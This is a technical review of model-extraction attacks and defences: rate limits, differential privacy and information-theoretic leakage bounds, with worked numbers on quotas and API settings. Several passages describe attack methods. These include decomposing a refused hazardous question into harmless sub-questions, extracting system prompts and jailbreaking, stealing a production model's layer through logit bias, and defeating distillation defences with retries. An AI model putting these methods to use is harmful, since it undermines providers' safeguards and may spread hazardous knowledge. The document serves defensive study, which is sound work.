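The proof-of-work design scores queries with a calculation from differential privacy, but the scores are not privacy guarantees. PATE's calculation is valid for answers that come from a noisy vote among the teachers. In this design, the provider uses the teachers' votes only to estimate the score, and the customer gets the original model's exact answer, which generally has no finite epsilon. The ordinary user's total of 2,576 is therefore not a bound on anything, and even as an epsilon it would be far too large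 to mean much.

Even if the answers did come from the noisy vote, the privacy guarantee would protect individual training records, not the model's capabilities. The MixMatch attack produced a nearly perfect copy with a lower total privacy loss than the ordinary user's, so any cap low enough to stop the attack would have stopped the ordinary user first.

Monitor's leakage total is also a score, as the spam filter test showed. Yan and colleagues add noise with a known epsilon, but if they apply it through the boundary method, every query outside the boundary zone still gets an exact answer. Boundary differential privacy has a guarantee, but it covers only two answers at a time.

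Later work exposed another weakness of leakage scores: the provider needs to know what normal use looks like. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) considers encoders, models that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in many tasks. Encoders don't choose between categories, so there are no votes for PATE to count. Customers may also have good reasons to send almost any image. The paper concludes that small puzzles could still prevent floods of requests, but that matching their difficulty to the leakage is hard. General-purpose language models have the same problem, since customers ask them about all kinds of subjects.

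*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) scores an encoder's customers differently, by how much of the encoder's range of possible outputs each has seen. It assumes that a customer with one task needs only a small part of that range. The more of the range a customer has seen, the more the provider lowers the quality of the answers. The provider also transforms the outputs differently for each account, which makes it harder to combine answers from several accounts.

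*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences can no longer rely on copiers sending unusual queries, partly because modern models learn from such varied data that few queries stand out. By 2026, research on language models had largely moved on to other methods. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences, none of which keeps a privacy budget, and finds that how well they work depends on the attack. Some look for suspicious queries, some alter answers to make them less useful for training, and others help the provider prove afterwards that a model is a copy.

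### Caliber and the cost of averaging out noise

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is designed for APIs that return a score for each possible answer, such as the four options of a multiple-choice question. These scores help copiers because they also show how plausible the model rates the options it doesn't choose. Caliber adds independent Gaussian noise to each score, but only for accounts that the provider already suspects.

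The same amount of noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, because models differ in how far apart their scores are. Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to S, the typical gap between a model's two highest scores:

$$v=\frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for all the models they tested. The provider can choose a target, such as 75% of normal accuracy, and read off the noise it needs. The tests covered eight language models, a model that answers questions about pictures, and 25 combinations of image classifiers and datasets. For the language models, accuracy was within 1.4% of the target on average.

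Caliber includes a theorem about copiers who repeat a query to average out the noise. If each reply has fresh noise, the error remaining after M repeats is at least v/M, whatever method the copier uses. A copier must therefore send every question at least 16 times to reduce the noise to a sixteenth of its original level. Differential privacy accounting gives a matching result, since the total rho for M answers with the same level of Gaussian noise is M times the rho for one.

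The experimental results are consistent with this. A copy of an image classifier had 60.5% accuracy without the defence and 50.0% with it. When the copier sent every image 16 times and averaged the replies, accuracy returned to 60.4%. When the provider added the same noise each time it received the same image, sending it 16 times gained nothing. A copier would then have to send slightly different versions of each image.

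The theorem covers one query at a time, and Wang and colleagues say that the minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model is still an open problem. Copiers can average out some of the noise without repeating a query, because similar queries have similar answers. When noise cut an image classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, three copies trained on the noisy answers were all more accurate than those answers, at between 49.3% and 51.5%.

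The language-model test used multiple-choice exam questions. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 72.0% right. Three smaller models improved by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points after learning from its scores on about 12,000 questions. When noise reduced the original's accuracy to 53.1%, the smallest still gained 2.3 points, but the other two ended slightly worse than they started. The noise protects the model well, but any honest customer whom the provider flags by mistake also gets much less accurate answers. Most customers of language models want free-form text, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

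They recommend combining Caliber with query limits, which would cap M. A renewable quota caps M only within each period, so a copier can spread the 16 repeats over several months.

### A guarantee about the copy itself

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, drop epsilon and define protection by how bad the copy must be. Let f be the original model and f̂ₙ the copy after n queries. The privacy level of a defence is

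$$\mathrm{PL}_n=\inf_{\text{attacks}}\;\sup_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f,\hat f_n)\right]$$

where ℓ measures the difference between the two. This is the expected error of the best copying method on the model that is hardest for it to copy. Defences are compared at the same utility loss, meaning the same average error in the answers that honest customers receive.

For simple models, it is possible to calculate how the copier's error under this definition shrinks as the number of queries, n, grows. If a model turns one number into another, with a limit on how steeply the output can change, and has no defence, ten times as many queries reduce the copier's squared error by a factor of about 100. If the provider adds independent noise of a fixed size to each answer, the factor is about 4.6. Noise that is strongly correlated from one answer to the next is harder to average out and can bring the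 factor down to about 1.6. Correlated noise is most effective when the provider sees a whole batch of queries before replying, but API customers expect an immediate answer to each query.

In all three cases the error still shrinks towards zero, so a copier with a renewed quota will eventually have an accurate copy. A provider could prevent this by adding the same constant to every answer. The copier would then learn the model plus the constant, and more queries wouldn't help. But someone who obtained a few true values elsewhere could work out the constant and subtract it.

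Wang, Yang and Ding also show that noise need not affect copiers and customers equally if the provider knows how the copier will train. For a copier who fits polynomial curves to the answers, they designed noise that resembles a more complicated curve. The copier fits that curve instead, and the copy's error is larger than the error honest customers see.

Their most realistic test used a hate speech classifier trained on about 160,000 sentences. If each query and each human label costs one cent, labelling the original training data costs more than $1,000, but a copier can get 90% of an undefended model's performance for $10. Independent noise made little difference, but shifting every answer towards the most common category among the copier's queries worked. The resulting copies put nearly every sentence in that category, so they were useless for detecting hate speech. A copier who suspected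 such a shift might be able to correct for it by labelling a few hundred sentences by hand, which would cost a few dollars at these prices.

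## Counting bits per answer instead of epsilon

Differential privacy set no useful limit on copying largely because epsilon measures the worst case, which can be infinite even if an answer reveals very little on average. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, is the average number of bits an answer reveals about a secret. It is finite for any secret with a finite number of possible values, so a provider can bound it even without adding calibrated noise to its answers.

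One bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The uncertainty about a secret S, called its entropy, is

$$H(S)=\sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{1}{P(s)}$$

For K equally likely values, this is log₂ K, so a four-digit PIN has an entropy of 13.3 bits. The mutual information between the secret and an answer Y is the average amount by which the answer reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(S;Y)=H(S)-H(S\mid Y)$$

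where H(S|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen Y.

In the earlier example, a phone reports a yes/no fact by randomised response. If an attacker starts at even odds, one report at epsilon 1 reveals 0.16 bits, leaving 0.84 bits of uncertainty, and one at epsilon 0.1 reveals 0.0018 bits. The hospital's exact patient count has no finite epsilon, but it reveals at most one bit about whether a certain patient has the disease, because a yes/no fact contains no more than that.

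A limit on the average number of bits revealed per answer can still allow a secret to leak in full. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing an entire 20-bit secret and otherwise reveals nothing. The average is 0.02 bits per answer, so a one-bit budget would allow 50 answers, which together have about a 5% chance of revealing the secret. The number of bits also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, whereas an epsilon guarantee holds for any prior beliefs.

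### Why bits add up

The information in a series of answers is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

$$I(S;Y_1,\dots,Y_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}I(S;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Before question i, the attacker has seen certain answers. These have changed the attacker's beliefs about the secret and may have influenced the choice of question. If the system uses fresh randomness, the next answer reveals however much that question reveals to someone with those beliefs. Let C be the largest amount that any question can reveal to anyone, whatever their beliefs. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel. No term in the sum can exceed C, so

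$$I(S;Y_1,\dots,Y_N)\le N\,C$$

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives additive bounds of this kind for answers that are independent given the secret and for questions chosen based on earlier answers. It compares the second case to communication with feedback, where the sender sees what has arrived before sending more.

The bound is often loose. For 31 of the phone's reports at epsilon 1, it allows up to 5 bits, but the secret contains only one. It is most useful for large secrets, because Fano's inequality converts it into a minimum number of questions.

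Suppose the secret has K equally likely values and the attacker's final guess is wrong with probability η. To clear up whatever uncertainty remains, someone would have to tell the attacker whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, they would also have to supply the true value, which takes at most log₂ K bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + η log₂ K, and the answers must have provided the rest:

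$$N\ge\frac{(1-\eta)\log_2 K-1}{C}$$

For example, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of guessing a random 128-bit key needs at least 115 truthful yes/no answers. If the system gives each answer by randomised response at epsilon 1, the minimum rises to 714. With a quota of 100 questions a day, the attacker can't finish before the eighth day.

A refilled quota is easy to account for in bits. The total released is at most the daily limit times the number of days. Renewal still doesn't cap the total, but the provider can compare it with the size of the secret to see how long the secret will last.

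### What a million tokens can carry

The simplest capacity limit comes from counting the possible answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 2^17 (131,072) tokens can reveal at most 17 bits per token, whatever the secret is and however skilled the attacker is. A million tokens carry at most 17 million bits, or about 2.1 megabytes.

Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and are completely unpredictable. At a million tokens a day, extracting them through the model's answers would take at least 470,000 days, or nearly 1,300 years. A quota on tokens therefore also limits the number of bits that can be extracted, but a quota on requests does so only if the provider also limits the length of each answer.

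Real quotas can be much larger. The lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 400,000 output tokens per minute. With a vocabulary of the same size, that is up to 1.2 gigabytes a day, and extracting a terabyte would take a little over two years. The limit holds only if customers receive just text. If an API also returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens as 32-bit numbers, those numbers alone could add 640 bits per token.

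This limit matters if someone has broken into the provider's servers and is sending out the weights disguised as answers. It is of little use for judging how well someone could copy the model's behaviour, because a copier doesn't need the weights. Very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, and a copier usually starts with a capable model that already contains much of the same information as the original.

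Copying a model can require few bits. In the first PATE experiment, the student model received 100 noisy labels, each with ten possible values. Each label carried at most 3.32 bits, so together they carried no more than about 332 bits, or 42 bytes, and the student learned the rest from its own images.

To apply Fano's inequality to behaviour, a provider would have to know K, the number of different behaviours the copier has to choose between. Nobody knows K for a language model, and it depends on how close the copy has to be and what the copier already knows. The limit is too generous for hazardous knowledge, since a million tokens a day could carry more than 300 procedures of 3,000 tokens each.

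### Bits per query in attacks on language models

A more useful limit would count only the bits about one particular secret. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to do this in *Bits Leaked per Query* for three types of attack. The attacker tries to recover the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model), to make the model produce content it should refuse (jailbreaking), or to recover text the developer has made the model forget (relearning).

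Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker always saw the model's answer, and in some tests also saw its visible reasoning, its logits (scores for possible tokens), or both. They trained a small language model to estimate how many bits this material revealed about the target, and counted the queries each attack needed, up to a limit of 2,000.

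Attacks took about a thousand queries with access to only the answer, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full visible reasoning. For attacks that revised their queries based on earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts didn't follow this pattern and needed far more queries.

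When Kaneko and Baldwin made the models choose their words less randomly, the estimated leakage fell and attacks took longer. Differential privacy adds randomness specifically to protect the secret, but Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that a language model's ordinary randomness exposes more of the information the model holds.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, states that if each query leaks I bits and a service allows N queries per hour, an attacker can gain at most N times I bits per hour. This budget in bits refills every hour. The query counts in the experiment are also small compared with commercial quotas. At 4,000 requests per minute, a thousand queries take 15 seconds.

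### Testing the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem about the minimum number of queries. For an attacker who will accept an error rate of η, they give it as

$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{I_{\max}}$$

where I_max is the most that any single query reveals about the target.

This can't be true in general. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin flip, and the model truthfully reports it when asked. The answer reveals one bit, so I_max is 1. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula requires ten queries, but the attacker knows the secret after one.

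The theorem can also fail when answers are noisy. The phone's reports at epsilon 1 reveal 0.16 bits each, and a majority vote over 31 of them is wrong about 0.3% of the time. The formula gives a minimum of more than 50 reports for that error rate.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The proof first uses Fano's inequality to show that N times I_max is at least the entropy of the secret minus the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. This uncertainty is less than log₂(1/η), so N times I_max is more than the entropy minus log₂(1/η). It doesn't follow that N times I_max is at least log₂(1/η).

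Fano's inequality still holds. For a yes/no secret at even odds, its exact form gives a minimum of seven reports at an error rate of 0.3%, which is consistent with the majority vote. For large secrets, the logarithmic formula follows from Fano's inequality as long as the limit on leakage per query is valid. At an error rate of 1%, "large" means at least 211 equally likely values. System prompts can easily meet this condition, but the yes/no outcome of a jailbreak can't.

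Kaneko and Baldwin's limit on leakage per query also has a problem, because it takes the maximum over all questions only for an attacker who still has their original beliefs about the secret. Suppose a system holds a random 1,000-bit document locked with a random 10-bit code, and both are secret. The attacker can ask one question to get the code. In another, the attacker submits a code, and the system returns the document if the code is right.

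At the start, asking for the code reveals 10 bits, while submitting a guess reveals just under one bit on average because a guess is right only once in 1,024 times. The first question can therefore reveal at most 10 bits. Using that maximum in Fano's inequality implies that recovering everything takes at least about 100 questions. But an attacker who asks for the code and then submits it needs only two, because the second answer reveals 1,000 bits to someone who knows the code.

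The maximum must therefore be taken over every belief the attacker could come to hold, as it is in the definition of the capacity C. In this example C is about 1,000 bits, and the corrected bound gives a minimum of two questions.

In the conference version of the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin leave the theorem unchanged but, for secrets with more than two values, assume that replies are independent and identically distributed given the secret. The original beliefs are then enough, but the assumption excludes attackers who adapt their questions, who did best in the experiments.

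None of this undermines the measured relationship between leakage and queries, which is an experimental finding. But all three methods of estimating leakage give lower bounds on mutual information, so the true leakage may be higher, and a provider needs an upper bound to set a safe quota. Fano's inequality, which is about guessing a fixed secret, also doesn't fit the jailbreak tests well. The target in those tests is whether a reply is harmful, which the attacker can see from the reply, and the hard part is finding a prompt that works.

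### Harmless questions with a harmful total

An employer can use counts that identify nobody to learn that someone is receiving prenatal care. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem with hazardous knowledge. An attacker splits a question the model would refuse into ordinary questions it will answer, then combines the answers. No single reply breaks a rule, so a filter that checks replies one at a time won't block any of them.

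They tested this with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, chosen because safety filters flagged them as dangerous. The questions stand in for hazardous knowledge, though experts did not consider them explicitly dangerous. A small model sent related, harmless-looking questions to a much larger one, and the researchers measured how much the answers raised the probability that the small model assigned to the correct choice.

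Their measure of leakage is

$$p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where p is the small model's probability for the correct answer. The first factor reduces the score if the attacker remains unsure. An increase from 10% to 90% counts as 2.9 bits, but an increase from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, although the probability rises ninefold in both cases.

The indirect questions extracted more information than an established automated jailbreak method and set off the filters less often. They also worked against versions of the large model that had been trained to refuse more reliably or to forget hazardous material.

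Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence they call information censorship. The provider chooses a limit, b, and changes its answers to keep the expected leakage about any protected question below b. The limit must hold for the worst choice of questions and for every set of starting beliefs the provider wants to guard against. Randomised response is one way to do this.

Suppose each exchange meets the limit separately. For k exchanges, they prove a bound of the form

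$$\text{total leakage}\le k\,b+\sum_{j=2}^{k}D_j$$

where D_j measures how far exchange j depends on the earlier ones, given the attacker's starting beliefs. The theorem is for a defence that treats each conversation separately, since an attacker can always open a new one.

To see why the dependence term is necessary, suppose the secret is one bit. The first answer is a random bit, and the second indicates whether the secret matches it. Neither answer reveals anything by itself, so b is zero, but together they reveal the secret. The dependence term accounts for that one bit. The simpler bound of N times C doesn't apply because it requires fresh randomness for each answer, and these two share a random bit. Glukhov and colleagues note that the dependence term is zero if the model's answers are deterministic or independent of each other, given the starting beliefs. The total is then at most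 k times b, and every refill of a quota raises k.

They also prove that what an honest user learns from an answer is at most b plus two other amounts. The first is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the protected question would still be about the user's own question. The second is how much the reply reveals in favour of permissible answers to the protected question. Someone planning a holiday loses little information, because knowing how to make a poison would not answer their question, but a toxicologist may lose nearly all of it, because their question has much the same answer as the poisoner's.

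This works better than making all possible models indistinguishable, which would ruin the answers for every customer, but only if the protected knowledge is narrow. Copiers and customers both want to know how the model answers ordinary questions. If the provider declared all of that protected, each answer could give a customer no more than about b bits of information.

Glukhov and colleagues don't offer a working system of this kind for a language model. To build one, a provider would have to find the worst set of questions among a vast number of combinations, for attackers whose existing knowledge it can only guess at. Glukhov and colleagues say that methods for making models forget hazardous material might lead to such a system, but that researchers would need to focus on methods with guarantees.

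### Noise set by a limit in bits

PAC privacy (short for "probably approximately correct") does come with working systems. *PAC Privacy* (2022) introduced it as a way to measure how hard it is to recover secret data from the output of any computation. The provider assumes the secret comes from a known distribution, runs the computation on many possible secrets, and measures how much the output varies. It then adds just enough Gaussian noise to keep the mutual information between the secret and the output below a chosen limit. No noise is needed if every possible secret gives the same output.

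The limit on mutual information restricts every kind of guess about the secret. Let s₀ be an attacker's best chance of success before seeing any output, and s the chance afterwards. Then

$$s\ln\frac{s}{s_0}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}\le I(S;Y)$$

The logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The original method had trouble with repeated questions. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) explain in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that setting the noise for each answer according to the secret's original distribution is not enough, because an attacker who has learned something from the first answer can choose a second question that exploits it, as with the locked document. Earlier solutions either let the total grow with the square of the number of answers or added as much noise as a worst-case method would.

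Zhu and colleagues instead have the provider track the beliefs of a perfectly informed attacker. After each answer, the provider updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and uses them to set the noise for the next answer. If each answer reveals at most b bits, N answers reveal at most N times b bits, even to an attacker who adapts their queries to earlier answers.

They tested this on image, text and tabular data. For each dataset, they drew 128 random subsets, each containing about half the records, and trained a model on each. They then picked one of the models at random to answer queries, and the secret is which one. To set the noise, the provider runs all 128 models on every query.

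On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the chosen model was 95.80% accurate without noise. With a limit of 2^-32 nats per answer, less than a billionth of a nat, it was still 87.79% accurate. Accuracy stays high because the models agree on the label for most photographs. Where they disagree, the noise already makes the answer close to a random pick among their labels, so tightening the limit further barely lowers accuracy.

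After a million answers, the total is at most 0.00023 nats, and an attacker guessing whether a particular photograph was in the training data is right at most 51.08% of the time. After about 477 million answers, the total reaches 0.11 nats and the limit on the attacker's accuracy rises to 73.11%. Zhu and colleagues point out that many services never answer that many queries, so a provider could set a lifetime budget and never refill it. But a single customer sending 4,000 requests per minute would use up a budget of 477 million answers in 83 days.

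The protected secret is which of 128 models was chosen. That choice contains only seven bits of information, so no number of answers could reveal more than seven bits about it. The guarantee does not hide the ability to classify photographs, which all 128 models share.

Zhu and colleagues collected 210,000 private answers about public photographs, kept the about 84,295 that were least likely to be wrong because of the noise, and trained a student model on them. The student was 91.86% accurate, better than the private answers themselves. A label with ten possible values carries up to 3.3 bits, so the 210,000 answers could carry up to about 700,000 bits. By the accounting, they revealed at most 0.00007 bits about which subset was the real one, so the student acquired most of the skill while using almost none of the budget.

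The paper lists model stealing among the attacks that its bound covers, with a success rate of under 1% after a million queries. But it assumes that the attacker knows enough to train all 128 models, and it defines success as identifying which of them is the real one, which someone copying the model doesn't need to do.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use the same accounting for text. The secret is again which of 128 models is answering. Each token counts as an answer, so T tokens reveal at most T times b. When the budget runs out, the system falls back on a public model. At about 83% of positions in the test text, all 128 models chose the same token, so the token revealed nothing about the secret, but the system still deducted b. The measured leakage was about 17% of the amount deducted. They treat model extraction as a separate threat because it targets what the model can do rather than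 which data it learned from.

A provider could try to protect skill this way by changing the list of possible secrets. Suppose the list contains only its best model and a mediocre one, and the attacker initially considers them equally likely. The provider sets a lifetime limit of 0.11 nats, which caps the attacker's chance of correctly guessing which model is answering at about 73%, averaged over all the answers the system might give. It divides the limit evenly over a million questions on which the two models disagree and adds fresh noise to each answer. Customers would then get the better model's answer to those questions about 50.02% of the time, hardly more often than the mediocre model's.

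## How many queries copying takes, and what a quota changes

Suppose copying a model takes N queries and the provider's quota allows q queries per day. A copier who uses the whole quota every day then needs

$$T=\frac{N}{q}$$

days. A million queries at 10,000 a day take 100 days. Cutting the quota to 5,000 doubles the wait to 200 days, but the copier still finishes. A refilled quota therefore delays extraction without capping it, unless the provider withdraws the model or its secrets lose their value first. If a model is worth copying for only 180 days, a copier can collect 1.8 million useful answers at 10,000 a day. This stops someone who needs two million, while someone who needs one million finishes with 80 days to spare.

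The wait is shorter if the quota grows with use, as it does at the large AI companies. If the daily quota starts at 10,000 and doubles every 30 days, the copier reaches a million queries after 62.5 days. Using several accounts shortens the wait further.

### What current limits allow

An API's tightest limit determines the delay. The lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 requests per minute, so a million short questions take about four hours. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the customer first reaches the limit of 400,000 output tokens per minute. This allows 576,000 answers a day, so a million take a little under two days. At this rate, a single account would need four weeks for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories.

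The monthly spending cap can be much tighter. If an answer costs one cent on average, the lowest tier's $500 cap allows 50,000 answers a month, so a million would take 20 months. But at that price 16 million answers would cost $160,000, which is below the highest standard tier's monthly cap of $200,000.

RAND warns that without rate limits, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs, but even the limits above let a customer collect thousands in a few minutes.

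### Simple models

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the equation-solving attack on logistic regression that Yan and colleagues later adapted to noisy answers. In the paper's tests, the attack took 41 queries on average, one for each unknown number in the model, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

Copying took more queries when the service returned only a label, such as "edible", without a probability. An older method that searches for the decision boundary needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the service returned probabilities. A method that repeatedly retrains the copy, using queries on the inputs where the copy's prediction is least certain, reached 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries. Rounding the probabilities was a weaker defence than hiding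 them. In tests on models with more than two categories, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three hindered the copier, who still did far better than with labels alone.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they trained using Amazon's commercial service. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. A quota of about 20 queries a day would make this attack take a month.

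### One layer of a production language model

Language models are far too large for this attack, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models. This layer, called the embedding projection layer, turns a list of h numbers into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. V is much larger than h, and every list of V scores is a combination of the same h patterns. After collecting slightly more than h full lists, the copier can calculate any new list from the earlier ones, and learns h from the point at which this becomes possible. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the layer itself, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation.

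No production API showed the full list. OpenAI's showed the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, beside a fifth that served as a common reference. Each query then revealed four scores. For a model with an h of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this comes to

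$$\frac{1{,}024\times 50{,}000}{4}=12.8\text{ million queries}$$

The published results fit this estimate. Copying the layer from OpenAI's ada model, which has an h of 1,024, took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. Copying it from the larger babbage took fewer than 40 million and cost $12. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the researchers found h for $200, and OpenAI confirmed the value. The researchers estimated that copying the whole layer would take up to 400 million queries and cost up to $2,000, but they did not do so, to keep the weights secure.

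Sending 20 million queries takes about five and a half years at 10,000 a day, but three and a half days at 4,000 a minute. A strict daily quota would have been a real obstacle to this attack, but today's per-minute limits would not.

The providers changed their APIs instead. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google made changes after a 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March. Both restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that from about 4 March a bias no longer removed tokens from the displayed list, and that the list could now contain 20 tokens rather than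 five.

These changes increase the number of queries the attack needs, but they don't rule it out. With a bias but no log probabilities, the best method in the paper needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. The example above would take about 190 million queries, or a month at 4,000 a minute.

Carlini and colleagues also considered a quota against this particular attack. Because the copier needs at least h scores for each prompt, the provider could limit the number of biased queries for any one prompt. The limit must not depend on h, or it would reveal h, and the provider would have to track prompts across all its customers.

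The stolen layer is a small part of the model and has no obvious practical use by itself. The researchers see no way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations before the last layer are not linear.

### Learning a whole model from full probabilities

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, look for a similar pattern in a model's behaviour as a whole. This behaviour can be described by a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible continuation followed by one more token. Each cell contains that last token's log probability, adjusted so that the average over all tokens is zero. The table is enormous, but if its rank is d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows, and a copier who knows those rows and the right weights can reproduce the model's answer to any prompt.

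The paper gives an algorithm for finding them, for an API that returns the full list of next-token probabilities. It starts with a few prompts and continuations, uses them to predict other probabilities, and checks the predictions against the model. When a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the error. In a table of rank d, only about d such surprises are possible at each position in the text, so the process ends. The number of queries is at most on the order of

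$$N\approx\frac{m^{13}\,d^{4}\,V}{\varepsilon^{4}}$$

where m is the length of the text in tokens and ε is the permitted difference between the copy and the original. Logarithmic factors are left out.

Computer scientists call this efficient because no quantity appears in an exponent. Learning from ordinary samples of text has no such guarantee, because even a rank-2 model can contain a pattern that researchers widely believe no efficient method can learn from samples alone.

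The formula doesn't help set a quota. For texts of 20 tokens, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, it gives about 4 × 10^33 queries. The proof shows that this many are enough, but a copier might need far fewer.

Real models also don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, which require the error from approximating the table with rank d to fall steeply as d grows. Golowich and colleagues found that for OLMo2-1B, an open model, the error fell only as about d^-0.1, so halving it would take roughly a thousand times the rank. Still, a simplified version of the algorithm, run on a very small story-writing model, produced a copy that wrote readable sentences.

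### What the top scores leave hidden

Most APIs that reveal token probabilities show them only for the K most likely tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this hides. If the API shows actual probabilities, the copier can add them up to work out how much is missing, but not how it is spread over the other tokens. The top 20 tokens left an average of 17.6% of the probability hidden for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that the researchers had trained on school maths problems.

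An API that shows only relative scores hides more, because the copier doesn't know the total. Any hidden token could have a score as high as τ, the lowest score shown. The largest possible difference between two sets of probabilities that both fit the visible scores is

$$U_K=\frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z+(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

where Z is the sum of e raised to each visible score. A value of 0 means that the copier knows everything, and 1 that the visible scores settle almost nothing. For the maths model, the average was 0.91 with 20 tokens shown and still 0.81 with 100. This is a worst case for each position in a text, and a copier who combines information from many positions may do better.

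Nie and colleagues found that hiding a model's probabilities did not stop its maths skill from being copied. Training on maths had raised the model's accuracy on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They took a copy of the model from before this training and measured how much of the gain it recovered from different kinds of answer.

| What the copy learned from | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
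|---|---|---|
| Top scores for the next token at each point in the problems | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All scores at the same points | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 written solutions | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The full lists of scores contain far more data than the written solutions, but the copy learned much less from them. The scores cover only the text of the problems, while the solutions show the reasoning from start to finish. The gap was smaller on programming tasks, where top scores recovered 46% of the gain, all scores 44%, and written programs 100%.

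The original and the copy had the same design and starting point, which makes copying unusually easy. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone relying on quotas, because all 2,000 solutions would fit into one minute's output allowance in the lowest tier for Claude Opus 5.5 if each were 200 tokens long.

### Prompts and retries

Providers can also alter the text a model returns so that it makes poor training material. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can judge such a defence without stating what the copier can do. They specify the query budget Q, the total number of calls to the API; the data budget D, the number of distinct prompts the copier has; and the interface, meaning the settings a customer can control and the information the API returns.

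Good prompts are hard to write, but repeating one takes only another call, so a copier with few prompts can use a large quota on retries. Earlier evaluations assumed instead that the copier sends each prompt once, so that Q equals D.

Libon and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defence that steers the model towards words expected to harm a student model trained on them. In the defence's original evaluation, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% and the defended model's by 20%. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 school maths problems and raised the query budget in steps from 5,231 to 20,924. The copier deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which requires no queries, and retried a problem up to twice if the answer was wrong.

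Deleting the repetitions recovered much of the lost accuracy even when Q equalled D. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student did almost as well as without the defence at the three weakest of the five defence settings tested. Some APIs also let the customer write the start of the model's answer. Starting every answer with "First" added about five percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student then recovered almost fully at all five settings.

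Under a quota of 10,000 queries a day, doubling the query budget lengthens the attack from about half a day to just over one day. A provider could lower the quota, but the defence also gives honest customers more wrong answers, so they have to retry too. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest testing defences against a copier who may send as many queries per prompt as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. Stronger settings of the defence raise this number, and at those settings such a copier came close to full recovery.

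The copier in these tests knew which answers were wrong because the maths problems come with solutions. Retrying would help less with essays or legal advice, where the copier would need some other way to pick out the good answers.

### Why a count of queries measures leakage poorly

Two queries that count equally against a quota can reveal very different amounts of information. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows that a single API call returning 20 log probabilities reveals the number format a model uses to calculate its scores, so even a quota of one query per day would not keep that format secret. The method indicated that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a 16-bit format.

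The data a copier already has can matter more than the quota. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues studied copies of a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023). An attack that started with no photographs and generated its own images used 20 million queries. A copier who had a tenth of the original training photographs sent only those photographs, a few thousand queries in total, and got a copy that was 79.2% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the original. With half of the photographs, the copy reached 92.1%.

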